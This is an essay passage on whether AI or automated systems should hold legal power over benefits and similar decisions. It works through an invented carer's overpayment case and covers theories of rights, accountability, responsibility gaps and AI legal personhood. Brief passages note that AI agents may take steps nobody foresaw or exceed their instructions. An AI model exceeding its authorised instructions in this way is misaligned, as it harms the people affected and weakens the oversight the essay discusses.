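# Whether AI systems should be allowed to decide people's legal rights and obligations

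## What it means to allocate a right or impose an obligation

Automated decision-making in government is the use of software to make, or help make, official decisions about people. Much of it is routine. Speed cameras feed systems that handle the whole penalty process, and Estonia grants some minor tax benefits automatically (Ferrari Zumbini, 2026, *Automated Administrative Decisions and Due Process*). In Norway, the immigration directorate's software approves some citizenship applications without a caseworker (Palmiotto, 2024, *When Is a Decision Automated?*).

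Systems like these change what a person can claim from the state or owes to it. A legal power is the ability, conferred by law, to change someone's rights or duties by an act or decision. A human who holds a public legal power, personally or by delegation, is an official. Whether software should hold such a power is disputed. The alternative is to keep an accountable human responsible for every right granted and every duty imposed, meaning someone who must explain and justify the decision to a body that can judge it and impose consequences. Mistakes can be very large. In *The application of public law values and principles in automated governance*, the UK Supreme Court justice Lord Sales (2025) recounts how Australia's Robodebt programme clawed back welfare payments on the false assumption that people earn their income evenly over time. The government later refunded A$740 million to more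 than 381,000 people.

### The carer's notice

In an invented example, Joan looks after her disabled brother and works irregular shifts in a shop. A statute entitles carers like her to £80 a week, less 50p for every pound of average weekly earnings above £100. An award by the benefits agency stays in force at the same rate until the agency revises it. The agency may recover overpayments, but it may waive some or all of a debt if recovery would cause hardship.

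Joan has been getting the full £80 a week for 26 weeks when a computer-generated notice arrives. Payroll records put her average earnings over that time at £160 a week, so her allowance falls to £50 from Monday and she must repay £780 (26 weeks at £30). But the records include £1,300 of back pay for work she did the year before, and the statute counts earnings in the period when the carer did the work. Without the back pay, her average is £110, the right allowance is £75 and the debt is £130. Versions of this example will differ in whether anyone at the agency looked at her file before the notice went out.

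The sums in this example are made up, but carers in the UK have faced the same predicament. The Department for Work and Pensions expects to review over 200,000 Carer's Allowance cases and to reduce, cancel or refund the debts of around 25,000 carers, according to the ministerial statement *Progress on responding to the recommendations from the Independent Review into overpayments* (UK Parliament, 2026). The minister attributed the reassessment to faulty guidance on averaging irregular earnings, in force from 2015 to 2025, and did not blame software. Many of those who received repayment demands had unknowingly exceeded the earnings limit for a benefit worth £86.45 a week, according to *Accountability and action at last for unpaid carers with Carer's Allowance overpayments* (Centre for Care, 2026). The UK government is now considering "automation of earnings" for the same benefit.

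### Rights, duties and powers

People use the word "right" for several different things. The American legal theorist Wesley Hohfeld (1879–1918) separated them, and legal philosophers still widely accept his scheme. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Rights* (2005) sets it out. A person has a *claim* that someone else do something if and only if that other person owes her a *duty* to do it. Joan's claim to £80 a week and the agency's duty to pay it were the same relation, described from each side. A *privilege* is the absence of a duty. Until the notice, Joan had a privilege to keep the money because she had no duty to hand any of it back.

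Claims, duties and privileges describe a legal position at a given moment. A *power* is the ability to change a legal position, either one's own or someone else's. In the encyclopedia's example, a ship's captain orders a midshipman to scrub the deck, which creates a duty the midshipman did not have before. A person subject to a power has a *liability*, which in Hohfeld's sense does not imply fault or debt. Kramer (2023) points out in *Hart on Legal Powers as Legal Competences* that a liability can even be welcome. Joan was under a liability of this kind when the agency first awarded her the allowance. A person has an *immunity* when the other party lacks the power to change their legal position. If the statute barred the recovery of debts more than six years old, Joan would be immune from any demand for them.

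The notice removes a right, Joan's claim to £30 of her weekly £80. It also imposes a duty on her to pay £780 and gives the agency a matching claim to that sum. It does this through two statutory powers, one to revise awards and one to recover overpayments. Nobody used a third power, to waive the debt. That power involves discretion, the lawful freedom to choose between outcomes after weighing the facts of a case.

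The British legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart worked out how the rules behind such powers differ from ordinary prohibitions. In *The Variety of Laws*, a chapter of *The Concept of Law* (1961), he contrasted the criminal law, which people must follow whether they wish to or not, with the law of wills, which tells those who want to make a will how to do so. Someone who forgets the second witness has failed to make a will but has committed no offence. Hart called power-conferring rules "recipes for creating duties", though he admitted that this was somewhat inaccurate. He rejected the view that invalidity is a sort of punishment for not following the rule. In an argument Kramer finds powerful, he said that a rule against theft would still make sense with no penalty attached, whereas a rule about how to make a valid will makes no sense if every document counts as one.

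A public body's decision can take effect even if the body had no power to make it. Hart's example is an English county court that could try disputes over land only up to a certain annual value. If the judge made an order about more valuable land, nobody committed an offence, but the order was defective. It still bound the parties until a higher court set it aside. Agency decisions generally work the same way in practice. Joan's payment drops on Monday whether or not the agency had the power to cut it, and it is up to her to challenge the cut.

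Hohfeld's definition of a power is so broad that, as Kramer notes, a criminal exercises one by making himself liable to arrest. Hart meant something narrower. On one reading of him, which Kramer takes from the legal theorist Visa Kurki, a person holds a legal competence only if she can bring about the legal result by an act *intended* to do so. Once she holds the competence, any act of hers that produces the result counts as exercising it, whether or not she intended the result. If software has no intentions of the relevant kind, it cannot hold a competence in this sense, and the obvious holder is the official who put the system into service. The definition allows this even if the official has never heard of Joan. But some act of the official's must still bring about the cut to Joan's allowance, and the only such act may be switching the system on months before.

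### Informing and deciding

If a friend who is an accountant runs the same payroll figures and tells Joan that she owes £780, her legal position doesn't change, even though the result matches the agency's. Nor does it change if a model puts the chance of an overpayment at 87 per cent, or a chatbot advises her to report her earnings. Calculations, predictions and advice provide information. Joan's claim to £80 stands until somebody with the power to act on that information does so.

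A system that only informs a decision can still harm people. Palmiotto surveyed automated systems in European migration and asylum offices and found that most of them triage applications, flag people as suspicious or generate evidence, and leave the decision to an official. Two such systems used by the UK Home Office decided nothing in legal terms. One sorted visa applicants by risk, partly on nationality, and the Home Office defended it as "only used to allocate applications, not to decide them". Applicants of certain nationalities were still more likely to be refused, and waited longer for an answer. The Home Office relied on the other, an automated voice recognition system, to accuse tens of thousands of students of cheating in an English test. It cancelled the visas of students with invalid results, and audits later showed that the system was full of errors.

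Some writers therefore prefer a wider idea of power. *Automatic Authorities* (2024) applies its title phrase to any computational system used to exercise power over people by substantially determining what they may know, what they may have and what their options will be, which could include a search engine. Legal power is narrower because it covers only changes to people's legal rights and obligations, whatever the size of the harm. A small parking fine is an exercise of legal power, but a change in search rankings can ruin a shop without altering any of its rights. The narrower idea is more useful here because the law has built its controls around the exercise of legal powers.

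### Where official powers come from and who checks them

In a case like Joan's, a benefits agency has only the powers that statute gives it. The statute names who holds each power and the conditions for using it. In England the holder has traditionally been a person. Sales explains that English judges developed public law by controlling individual human administrators, with no concept of the state as a legal actor. Legislatures have since allowed computers to make some decisions. Section 2 of the UK's Social Security Act 1998 lets benefit decisions be made by an officer or by "a computer for whose operation such an officer is responsible". The social security law guide published by Services Australia, the country's benefits agency, lists a similar provision, which lets the head of the department arrange for computer programs to make decisions.

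Whoever holds a power must stay within it. English courts ask whether the procedure was proper, whether the decision fell within the legal limits of the power, and whether a reasonable decision-maker could have made it. In some cases they also ask whether the decision was proportionate, and statutes on human rights, equality and data protection add further requirements. Joan has at least two such complaints, because nobody gave her a chance to explain the back pay and the statute did not allow the agency to count it.

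In judicial review, a court examines whether a decision was lawful but does not remake it. If Joan won, the court would normally quash the notice and leave the agency to decide again. Courts can also review how a system was designed, as in *Johnson* (2020), which Sales discusses at length. Universal Credit, a British benefit for people on low incomes, falls when a claimant's earnings rise, and its regulations counted whatever pay arrived within each monthly assessment period. When a payday fell on a weekend or bank holiday and the employer paid on a different day, two salaries could land in one period and the benefit dropped sharply. The government argued that automated calculation for millions of claimants needed simple inputs. The Court of Appeal held the arrangement irrational because it was designed to ignore these changes in payday, even though nobody had miscalculated.

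In merits review, a reviewer, usually a tribunal, decides the case afresh on the facts and can substitute a better outcome. A tribunal hearing Joan's case could look at her payslips, set the allowance at £75 and the debt at £130, and, if its jurisdiction allowed, consider whether hardship justified waiving that debt. Merits review is the more useful remedy for a mistake about one person's back pay, but a judgment on legality may help more people when the flaw is in the method the agency applies to every carer.

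### Five ways to produce the same notice

Joan's notice could read identically, word for word, under five quite different arrangements.

The software might only average the payroll figures and work out £780. An official then opens the file, asks about the £1,300, and decides whether to revise the award and whether to pursue the debt. In that case, the official's act changes Joan's position. The Department for Work and Pensions has described its own practice in roughly this way, saying that automation replaces "rules-based processing steps" and that the decisions remain separate. *Reforming Benefits Decision-Making* (2021), a report from the British law reform charity JUSTICE, records that description but says that automation was in many cases leading to significant errors in the decisions.

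The software might instead recommend an outcome. The official's screen shows a proposal, "reduce to £50, recover in full", with a button to accept it. The proposal covers the waiver as well as the sums, so it includes the part of the case that calls for judgment. Legally the official still decides, but how much she decides in practice depends on whether she examines the case or just presses the button. People tend to accept a machine's output without enough scrutiny, which is known as automation bias.

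In a third arrangement the software decides and an official may override it. "Decides" here means that the output takes legal effect without a person considering the individual case, and it implies nothing about what the machine understands. The notice goes out overnight and the allowance goes down on Monday. If Joan telephones, an official can look at the payslips and replace the result. Austrian law, on Ferrari Zumbini's account, requires an earlier opportunity to intervene, because the person affected must be able to ask for a human assessment before the automated process ends.

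If the agency cannot override the software, the software decides and a person acts only on appeal. Phone staff can tell Joan what the notice means and how to appeal, but they cannot change the decision. She has to realise that the figure is wrong, find out why, and file in time. Otherwise, no human considers her case. A system may work this way for some outcomes and not for others. The EU's rules for its travel authorisation scheme, ETIAS, provide for automatic approval when a traveller's data produce no match against databases and risk rules. A match sends the application to a human, so only people can refuse.

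Finally, the software may decide with nobody able to change the result, because the agency has no override and no court or tribunal has jurisdiction. This is close to hypothetical in law. Ferrari Zumbini found no legal system in the comparison that exempts machine-made decisions from judicial review. But agencies can come close to it in practice, as Australia did when it introduced an aged-care assessment tool without an override for assessors. A right to go to court also does little to help a carer who cannot tell from the notice what went wrong.

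The last three arrangements are autonomous in the sense that matters for legal power, because Joan's rights and duties change before any person has considered her case. They differ in how easily someone can correct the result afterwards. The first two are not autonomous, although an official who accepts every recommendation unread makes the second much like the third. Legal tests for wholly automated decisions, such as Article 22 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation, need to account for that borderline case.

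### Rules, learned models and agents

Nothing so far has depended on whether the software is artificial intelligence. Producing Joan's notice takes only a *rules-based system*, which is software that applies instructions people wrote in advance. Here the instructions are to average the earnings, subtract £100 and halve the remainder. Sales describes this as "if A, then B" logic and notes that it is not properly AI. *Johnson* concerned such a system. When a rules-based system goes wrong, a person wrote or approved the faulty instruction, and someone with access to the code and the statute can usually find it.

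A *learned model* is software that turns inputs into outputs using patterns fitted to data instead of rules written by developers. An agency might train one on thousands of past files to estimate which carers have undeclared earnings, and reduce the allowance of anyone who scored above a threshold. Joan's score might reflect her job, her hours and the pattern of her bank deposits. No line of code would state how to treat back pay, and the agency might be unable to explain the score to her or defend it in court. Lawyers and computer scientists call this the black box problem.

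The most recent systems are *language-model agents*. A large language model is a learned model that produces text, and an agent connects one to tools so it can carry out a series of steps. An agent could read Joan's payslips, write to her employer about the £1,300, and draft and send the notice. It might well catch the mistake that the simple formula missed. It might also follow different steps for two similar files, or take a step that nobody at the agency foresaw. *Law at the Speed of AI* (2026), which examines the legal basis for such acts, observes that the law of agency and employment often leaves the scope of someone's authority implied and tests its limits only after the person has acted. It proposes that whenever an AI agent acts, a machine should be able to verify at that time that the agent is tied to an identified legal person.

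These differences affect how errors arise and how hard they are to explain, but they do not settle whether anyone validly exercised a legal power over Joan. A three-line formula that cuts her allowance overnight is autonomous in the relevant sense, whereas a highly capable agent that drafts a memo for an official is not. The British provision on computers does not distinguish between techniques either. *Good decision making*, an article in the barristers' magazine Counsel, notes that the provision presumes human responsibility for operating the computer, and that Parliament passed it long before large language models came into general use. In 1998 an officer responsible for a benefits computer could, at least in principle, read the rules it applied. The section's wording is the same today, but the officer responsible for a learned model or an agent may have no such rules to read.

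## The accountability argument for human decision-makers

An officer who answers for a benefits computer, but has no rules to read, will struggle when Joan asks why her allowance fell. A common argument for keeping legal power in human hands starts from that difficulty. It has five steps:

1. A public body that changes a person's rights or duties owes that person a justification.
2. Justification requires someone who can be questioned, judged and made to bear consequences.
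3. Software cannot be that someone.
4. Naming a human who neither made the decision nor could change it does not supply one.
5. So the power must stay with an accountable human.

Philosophers, political theorists and lawyers mostly defend these premises one at a time. Together, the premises don't require a person to decide every case, because an official who did not make a decision but *could* change it passes the test in (4). By this argument, an agency is unacceptable if its staff can only tell Joan what her notice means, but it may be acceptable if they can look at her payslips and replace the result. The argument doesn't depend on software making more mistakes than people do. It also differs from the claim that a machine's judgment is an affront to Joan's dignity even when it is correct.

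### What it takes to be accountable

The Dutch public administration scholar Mark Bovens, in *Analysing and Assessing Accountability* (2007), complained that the word "accountability" had become "a dustbin filled with good intentions". He defined it narrowly as a relationship between an actor and a forum, such as a court, a minister, a parliament or an auditor. The actor must explain and justify what it did. The forum can ask questions and reach a verdict, and the actor may suffer or benefit as a result.

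The consequences can be informal, such as bad publicity or pressure to resign, and they can include having a decision blocked or amended. Some scholars would leave consequences out of the definition, but Bovens kept them in because an actor who cannot face any is merely supplying information. An ombudsman with no power to punish still fits the definition, since parliament can take up the findings. Publishing a system's source code is not accountability in this sense, because transparency by itself involves no forum. Accountability is also retrospective for Bovens, so consulting carers before a system goes live may be wise, but he would call it participation.

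In Joan's case the actor is the agency or one of its officials, and the obvious forum is a tribunal. Joan is not the forum, because she can complain but can't impose consequences. This leaves a gap between the first two premises. A clear letter might justify the decision to Joan even if nobody was accountable for it, and a parliamentary inquiry might hold the agency to account without Joan ever learning why she owes £780. The two are connected because Joan can't check the letter alone. She doesn't know which payroll records the agency used or how the statute treats back pay. An official who may have to defend the figures before a tribunal has a reason to get them right, which gives Joan some reason to believe them.

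### By what right

*Regulating for AI Legitimacy* (Abiri, 2026) argues that good performance does not by itself give a decision-maker authority. This challenges the view that a correct answer needs no further justification. On that view, if the statute gives Joan £75 a week, the statute justifies paying her £75, whoever or whatever does the sum. Abiri defines legitimacy as the widespread belief among people subject to a power that those who hold it exercise it rightfully. People want to know who set the rules, for what reasons, and how to challenge the results. Social media platforms gave far more people the means to speak in public, but still faced a crisis of legitimacy because users asked why a handful of firms should govern speech at all.

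That claim is about what people will accept, whereas premise (1) is about what the agency owes. People can accept a system that treats them badly or reject one that treats them fairly. Engin, Gordon and colleagues (2026) give a moral version of the argument in *Governing Well in the Algorithmic Age*. They hold that authority comes from the people subject to it, so an unbroken chain of authorisation must connect each governing decision to those people. Traditionally, the chain ran from civil servant to minister to parliament to voters.

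The premise seems to hold for Joan's debt. It is weaker for benefits, since few people demand to know why the state granted them a tax allowance, though auditors can ask on behalf of the other taxpayers who fund it.

Abiri suggests that an agency that cannot explain every output could instead publish stable principles stating what the system is for and what it will not do, send short letters of reasons when the stakes are high, and offer a predictable second look that produces a responsive answer. If those are adequate substitutes, the duty to justify allows a good deal of automation, though much then depends on who takes the second look.

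### Why software cannot be the one who answers

A language-model agent can already do much of what Bovens asks of an actor. It could explain Joan's notice, answer a tribunal's follow-up questions, and admit the mistake about back pay. Engin and colleagues call this answerability. Officials can log a system's outputs, inspect its logic and audit its performance, but Engin and colleagues hold that accountability also requires a human or an institution that bears responsibility and that others can sanction, remove or overrule.

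An agency can easily remove or overrule software, so the premise must rest on sanctions. In 2017 the computer scientist Joanna Bryson and the legal scholars Mihailis Diamantis and Thomas Grant examined whether the law could impose duties on "synthetic persons" and enforce them. They accepted that a machine could be a legal person. Legal personality is a fiction that a legal system confers when doing so is useful, and legislatures and courts have conferred it on companies, rivers and a national park. A legal system can also confer some rights and duties and withhold others. Whether machines should have legal personality therefore depends on whether it would serve the people the legal system exists to protect.

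They thought it would not, because a duty means little without a way to enforce it. A machine can pay damages only if it has money, and its account can easily be emptied. When a human debtor runs out of money, courts still have other remedies, from an apology to prison. For a machine, these are unavailable, unsatisfying or ineffective. People with something to hide would then have an incentive to act through machines.

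In *A Moral Agency Framework for Legitimate Integration of AI in Bureaucracies*, Schmitz and Bryson (2025) apply similar reasoning to government offices. A bureaucracy controls its members through reward and punishment, which works only on members who reliably respond to penalties. Humans have a permanent aversion to losing money, rank or liberty. Developers can build an AI system that responds to incentives, but they, an operator or an intruder can remove that response just as easily. The argument doesn't depend on whether AI systems are conscious or feel pain. Earlier philosophers had proposed monitoring, disconnecting and deleting a misbehaving program as ways to censure it, but Schmitz and Bryson compare this to swatting a fly and see little value in describing either as holding something responsible.

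A reasonable objection to this argument is that software is easy to correct, though someone else always has to want the correction. If a tribunal finds that an agency's system mishandles back pay, the agency can retrain it and test it on a thousand similar files. That may change the system's behaviour more reliably than a reprimand changes an official's, but the agency does it because judges, ministers or newspapers press it to. Much of the value of accountability also comes before any verdict. Bovens notes that actors who expect a hostile verdict adjust their conduct in advance. Developers could train a system to imitate that caution, but it would last only as long as they chose to keep it.

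Engin and colleagues also make an argument that does not rely on penalties. They hold that the accountable agent must be human because authorisation is structurally a relationship between humans, and they leave open whether humans judge better. This argument seems hasty. Under the British provision on computers, voters elect a parliament, parliament passes a statute, and the statute lets a computer decide. Formally, that chain of authorisation is complete. It still looks defective if nobody at the end of it stands to lose anything by getting Joan's case wrong, but that objection depends on sanctions again. The provision itself keeps a responsible officer in the chain.

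### Agencies and companies

People hold benefits agencies to account, so human beings aren't the only ones who can answer for a decision. Bovens allows the actor to be an organisation because so many people contribute to a policy that an outsider often can't tell who did what. Political scientists call this the problem of many hands. A forum can respond by pursuing the organisation as a whole, or the person at the top, who takes the blame in public and deals with subordinates in private. It can also hold any member responsible for the whole, which is seldom fair, or judge each individual by his or her own contribution. Courts often pursue the organisation because they then don't have to work out which official did what. Most Western countries accept that organisations can be liable in civil, administrative and even criminal law. Criminal liability seldom extends to central government, however,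 and when Bovens wrote, it did so only in Norway, Denmark and Ireland.

So accountability does not always need an identified individual. Gervais (2021), in *Towards an effective transnational regulation of AI*, gives a reason to think this does not defeat the premise about software. A company is a legal fiction, and people decide what it does. Law can influence conduct only by influencing people, and a rule addressed to a company works because directors and employees read it and have something to lose. The same is true of a public agency. A fine would come out of public money, so the pressure falls on the managers and ministers who have to explain it. An organisation can answer for its conduct because it has people inside it, and a program does not.

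The analogy poses a bigger problem for the conclusion. If Joan can hold the agency to account without identifying who was at fault, perhaps she can also hold it to account for its software. Private companies already have to answer for theirs. *Law at the Speed of AI* cites *Moffatt v Air Canada* (2024), in which a Canadian tribunal rejected the airline's argument that its chatbot was responsible for its own statements. In November 2026, California sued OpenAI over alleged cyberattacks involving the company's agents.

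Administrative law also offers a precedent for delegating to something one doesn't fully understand. *(When) Should We Delegate AI Governance to AIs?* (2025) points out that American agencies are often more expert than Congress and the courts, and that the law lets them hold power while sharply limiting it. Legislators don't decide individual benefit cases or follow all the technical reasoning behind them, yet few people conclude that agencies are beyond control. The paper argues that scholars have mostly asked how AI will change administrative law and neglected what administrative law could teach about delegating to AI.

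A minister who answers for a caseworker's decision can send for the caseworker, ask what happened and impose discipline. Every subordinate in the organisation answers to someone. If software made the decision, the minister has to turn to whoever designed, bought, installed or monitored it. Engin and colleagues fear that in welfare, immigration and child protection these people will all blame one another. They think having one AI system review another doesn't help, because it lengthens the chain of delegation without ending it at a person who can bear responsibility.

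However, this contrast overstates how accountable human officials are, since having a person make the decision does not guarantee that they will answer for a mistake. Schmitz and Bryson describe a "public service bargain" in which officials give up much of their discretion and in return carry little or no blame for decisions that follow the rules. A caseworker who applied the faulty averaging guidance behind Britain's Carer's Allowance debts could fairly have said that the guidance required it. Responsibility for the guidance lay higher up, as it would for a faulty formula.

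### Legal personality for AI systems

A more direct challenge to the premise is to make it possible to hold software itself accountable. In 2017 the European Parliament asked the European Commission to consider giving the most sophisticated robots the status of "electronic persons", which would make them responsible for making good any damage they caused.

*A Pragmatic View of AI Personhood* (2025) shows how this idea could work. One model is the Roman *peculium*, a fund that a slave managed and that capped the owner's liability for the slave's dealings. An AI system might hold a bank account and shut down when the account was empty. It might have to pay for its computing power, or it might lose access to communication networks if it misbehaved. Such penalties would give certain kinds of behaviour predictable negative consequences, which might also deter other systems, and they could be a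 means of reform. The paper also draws on a game-theoretic argument by the law professor Peter Salib and the philosopher Simon Goldstein (2024) that giving AI systems rights in private law would help deter them from causing harm.

The same paper identifies a serious obstacle, which it calls a lack of "identity friction". A person who wants to escape a penalty cannot easily acquire a new body and a new set of relatives, whereas software faces no such difficulty. *How Should the Law Treat Future AI Systems?* (2025) asks which instance is the legal person if a company runs many copies of a model, and whose obligations survive if it merges two models. For current systems, it argues, legal personality would create more incoherence than it removed, and the AI companies arguably already provide enough legal persons.

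A new legal person could also shield those who should pay from the victim's claims. Bryson, Diamantis and Grant illustrated this danger with the International Tin Council, which a group of states set up and used to try to corner the world tin market. The Council borrowed heavily and could not pay its creditors when the price of tin collapsed. The creditors sued the member states in the English courts and lost, because their contracts were with the Council.

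Joan could face a similar problem. Suppose the agency gives its benefits agent legal personality and a £1 million fund to compensate people it wrongs. The money comes from the agency, so while the fund lasts, Joan gets only what the agency could have paid her directly. Now suppose 2,000 carers have each repaid £650 too much, as Joan will if she pays the £780 in full. The fund runs out after compensating 1,538 of them. If the fund also caps what the agency owes, as the *peculium* capped the owner's liability, the remaining 462 get nothing.

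The fund might not deter anyone either. Losing £1 million matters to the agent only if its developers have made it matter, and they can reverse that. The people who could have prevented the mistake know in advance the most it can cost them. Legal personality may be more useful in commerce, where AI systems might need to make contracts and keep them. When AI systems exercise public power, a sanction on the software may neither deter nor compensate anyone. That objection seems decisive to me for now, although persistent systems with hard-to-change identities would weaken it.

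### Control, knowledge and the responsibility gap

According to premise (4), if software can't answer for its decisions, it isn't enough for an agency to name an official who will. The best-known support for this premise comes from Matthias's *The responsibility gap* (2004). A responsibility gap occurs when harm is done and no person meets the usual conditions for being responsible for it. For Matthias, those conditions are knowledge of the relevant facts and control, meaning the ability to choose freely between courses of action.

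With an ordinary machine, somebody meets these conditions for responsibility. The operator knows from the manual what the machine will do, and so takes on responsibility along with control. If the machine doesn't work as the manual describes, the manufacturer is responsible. Similarly, the programmer is always responsible for errors in a conventional program. Learning machines are different because nobody can read what they have learned as rules, and a system that keeps learning in use has to make mistakes to improve.

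One of Matthias's examples is a lift system that adapts to the traffic in an office tower. It leaves an executive waiting on the 34th floor for half an hour, and the executive misses an important meeting. The manufacturer could not have predicted this, because the system had changed its own parameters since installation. Nobody had enough control to deserve the blame. Matthias thought society would not give up such machines and would have to deal with the gap in its morality and laws.

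By this reasoning, there is no responsibility gap when a three-line formula produces Joan's notice, because the person who approved the instruction to average everything in the payroll records could have known what it would do. Matthias's argument applies to learned models and agents, so it can't support a general ban on automated decisions.

*Four Responsibility Gaps with Artificial Intelligence* (Santoni de Sio and Mecacci, 2021) offers a broader diagnosis, distinguishing gaps in blame, in people's ability to explain themselves to each other, in public accountability, and in the readiness of engineers and users to prevent harm. Their account of public accountability builds on Bovens. When a benefits office automates, discretion moves from caseworkers to data analysts and the specialists who turn legislation into code. Many of them work for private contractors, who answer to no electorate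 and may refuse to disclose how their systems work. This can happen with ordinary code, so their account fits Joan's formula better than Matthias's theory does.

Other writers doubt that Matthias's gap is as wide as he thought. Yeung (2018), in *A study of the implications of advanced digital technologies (including AI systems)*, a draft study for the Council of Europe, traces the gap to a particular theory of responsibility that concentrates on the conduct of the person who acted and gives too little weight to the victim's interest in security. Responsibility for violating someone's rights is generally strict, so the victim need not prove fault. According to *Law at the Speed of AI*, the legal test is whether the *kind* of harm was foreseeable. An organisation that knows agents sometimes exceed their instructions cannot defend itself by saying it did not foresee exactly how its own agent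 would do so.

*Moral Responsibility and Autonomous Technologies* argues that autonomous systems need not create a responsibility gap and that such a gap is not necessarily a problem. Santoni de Sio and Mecacci discuss a version of the second claim from the philosophers Simpson and Müller. Bridges sometimes collapse without anyone being to blame, and society accepts this if the builders took all reasonable precautions. Santoni de Sio and Mecacci agree that some gaps in blame are acceptable, but they reply that nobody has yet settled what precautions are reasonable for AI, so the comparison assumes what it needs to show.

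These replies are persuasive about compensation and, in many cases, about blame. But premise (4) can be defended without Matthias's argument, because accountability demands less than blame does. A minister can be accountable for a decision they never saw and could not have predicted. A merely nominal official, however, can neither explain Joan's decision nor do anything about it. Schmitz and Bryson borrow the phrase "moral crumple zones" from Elish (2019) for people who take the blame for systems they could not control. If Joan's notice carried such a person's name, the tribunal would have someone to criticise, but Joan would still lack a justification for the decision.

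### Answering for a system and answering for a decision

Most proposals for responsible automation rely on an official who chooses, tests and monitors the system but does not decide every case. Schmitz and Bryson argue that the official need not understand the system's inner workings. Comparing inputs with outputs can show whether it does its job, much as a manager can supervise staff without knowing how their brains work. When a system obscures who is responsible, they blame the design of the technology and the institution, which means that an agency could have chosen differently.

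Artzt and deVadoss reach a similar position in *Agentic AI Is acting, but the law still assumes humans*, from the perspectives of a lawyer and an AI researcher. They argue that legal duties should follow from the choice to let an agent act without prior review. In their view, the organisation should define the agent's authority in advance, and human oversight counts only if the overseer has the information, authority and time to stop an action before it does harm.

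Suppose the agency's head of automated decisions tests a machine-learning model on 10,000 old files that experienced staff have rechecked. The model gets 97 per cent right, compared with 94 per cent for the original caseworkers. She puts it into service and checks a sample every month. Out of 200,000 notices a year, about 6,000 will be wrong, compared with 12,000 before. A parliamentary committee can question her about the system, judge her choices and call for her dismissal, so she is fully accountable for it in Bovens's sense.

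Joan is one of the 6,000. She wants to know why the agency counted pay for work she did the year before, and telling her that the model is right 97 per cent of the time does not answer her. Nor does it answer anybody else who gets a notice, including people who owe exactly the sum demanded. Matthias dismisses a similar statistic about lifts as "not a useful answer to the responsibility question". Answering for a system is different from answering for what it did to one person. The head of automated decisions may have done her job well, and Joan's notice may still be unlawful.

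How much this matters depends on the system. With a written formula, the two answers are largely the same. The instruction to average all payroll receipts is the reason for Joan's figure, so the official who approved the instruction can defend it before a tribunal, and the tribunal can tell the official that the statute forbids it. The answers differ when a learned model produces a figure that isn't based on a rule, or when Joan's hardship requires a judgment that no rule provides.

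Good results on old files are less reassuring when the system is an agent, because it may take different steps on each file. Artzt and deVadoss add that harm from agents tends to come from a combination of problems, such as poor data, excessive authority and vague instructions, and rarely from one defective step. When several agents work in sequence, one can also treat an earlier agent's mistake as established fact. A full log of each step would help and might well record more than a caseworker's notes do. But Schmitz and Bryson warn that digital systems do not automatically produce the records needed for accountability. Agencies have to ask for them when they buy the system.

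An official can still provide the missing accountability by taking responsibility for the individual case afterwards. Suppose the agency must reopen Joan's file if she asks. An official then looks at the payslips and answers for the decision about her, either by correcting the notice or by defending the original figures before the tribunal. Since accountability in Bovens's sense is retrospective, the official need not have been involved before the notice went out. Engin and colleagues also require that challenges reach a human authority able to bear responsibility, and an official with a real power to reopen the file would meet that requirement. The accountability argument therefore supports having an official who is able, and obliged, to take up any particular person's case and answer for the decision, but it does not support requiring a human to decide every case.

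This official can explain the fresh decision but still can't say why the model arrived at £780. A defender of human decision-making could object to that, but Joan mainly needs the right figure and a reason she can dispute, and a fresh decision gives her both. A more serious worry is that the official sees only the cases that people bring. If one in five of the 6,000 complains, 4,800 wrong notices will stand without anyone having answered for them individually. At the same rate of complaint, the old caseworkers would have left 9,600 standing, though a person would have considered each one. Accountability alone does not show which is worse.

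Monitoring can reduce the number of uncorrected mistakes. If a monthly sample of decisions reveals a mistake about back pay, the head of automated decisions can search for every carer with a similar lump sum and reopen their cases, whether or not they complained. This is easier with software that has treated them all alike than with hundreds of caseworkers who each read the guidance differently. An agency that takes decisions away from its caseworkers should therefore have a duty to look for its own mistakes.

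## Whether people are owed a human decision-maker even when software is accurate

Suppose nothing goes wrong in Joan's case. The software correctly classifies the £1,300 as back pay, sets her allowance at £75 and calculates the debt as £130. It gives her a chance to comment before anything takes effect, and it does not waive the debt because her savings easily cover it. A minister is accountable for the system, and an official will reopen her file if she asks. An experienced caseworker would have sent her the same letter, but no person thought about Joan before this one went out.

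If the letter still wrongs her, the reason must be something other than the sum or a lack of accountability. Some writers think the state has failed to respect her. Others say that only someone who could be in her position should judge her, or that citizens must be able to understand how public power is used and take part in using it.

### Bearing the weight of a decision

Susienka (2026), in *Bearing the Moral Weight*, argues that an automated decision can degrade someone even when it is correct. The argument starts from recognition respect, the philosopher Stephen Darwall's term for the respect people deserve simply because they are moral agents. Susienka holds that when a person in a position of responsibility makes a life-altering decision about someone, this respect requires the decision-maker to bear its moral weight. A judge does so by endorsing the sentence as her own judgment about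 this defendant, aware of what it will do to his life. An AI system cannot, because it lacks self-consciousness, a human body and the shared vulnerability that makes compassion possible. A fully automated sentence therefore fails to respect the defendant, even if every expert would have chosen the same one and a human official reads it out.

This argument is about who takes responsibility for a correct decision, whereas the accountability argument was mostly about who answers for mistakes. It is also narrower. Susienka limits it to high-stakes decisions, probably those about liberty, health and relationships, and focuses on people such as judges and doctors who already have duties to the person concerned. Public debate would settle exactly which decisions qualify. Susienka accepts that automation may sometimes be the best option available, and that someone with experience of biased courts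 might prefer an AI judge. The argument probably doesn't cover Joan's £130 debt, but it might cover the loss of her whole allowance if she then had to stop looking after her brother.

The weak point in the argument for a human decision-maker is its assumption that human decisions show respect. A caseworker who must clear 60 files by five o'clock feels little moral responsibility for each one. In *A Right to a Human Decision* (2020), the legal scholar Aziz Huq doubts that people generally get more respect from an official than from a machine. Officials who process claims in bulk may judge people in a few minutes or take a dislike to them. A claimant may also find it humiliating to have a powerful stranger go through her failings, which an impersonal process could spare her.

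Susienka could reply that the duty exists even if the rushed caseworker neglects it. That is fair, but to secure respect for Joan, a right to a human decision would have to include a right to a human with enough time to take her case seriously. A state that won't pay for that time can hardly cite her dignity as a reason to deny her accurate software.

Susienka also worries about the people who hand their decisions over. Officials who apply a rule to one person after another have to keep considering whether it is fair. A caseworker who had taken 50p in the pound from several hundred carers might decide the rate is too harsh, and say so. Drawing on the American philosopher John Dewey, Susienka fears that citizens who leave such judgments to machines will stop feeling responsible for their society. This is a prediction about behaviour, and the record of human officials gives it little support.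 Britain's faulty guidance on carers' earnings lasted ten years, although people worked with it every day.

### Judges who could stand trial

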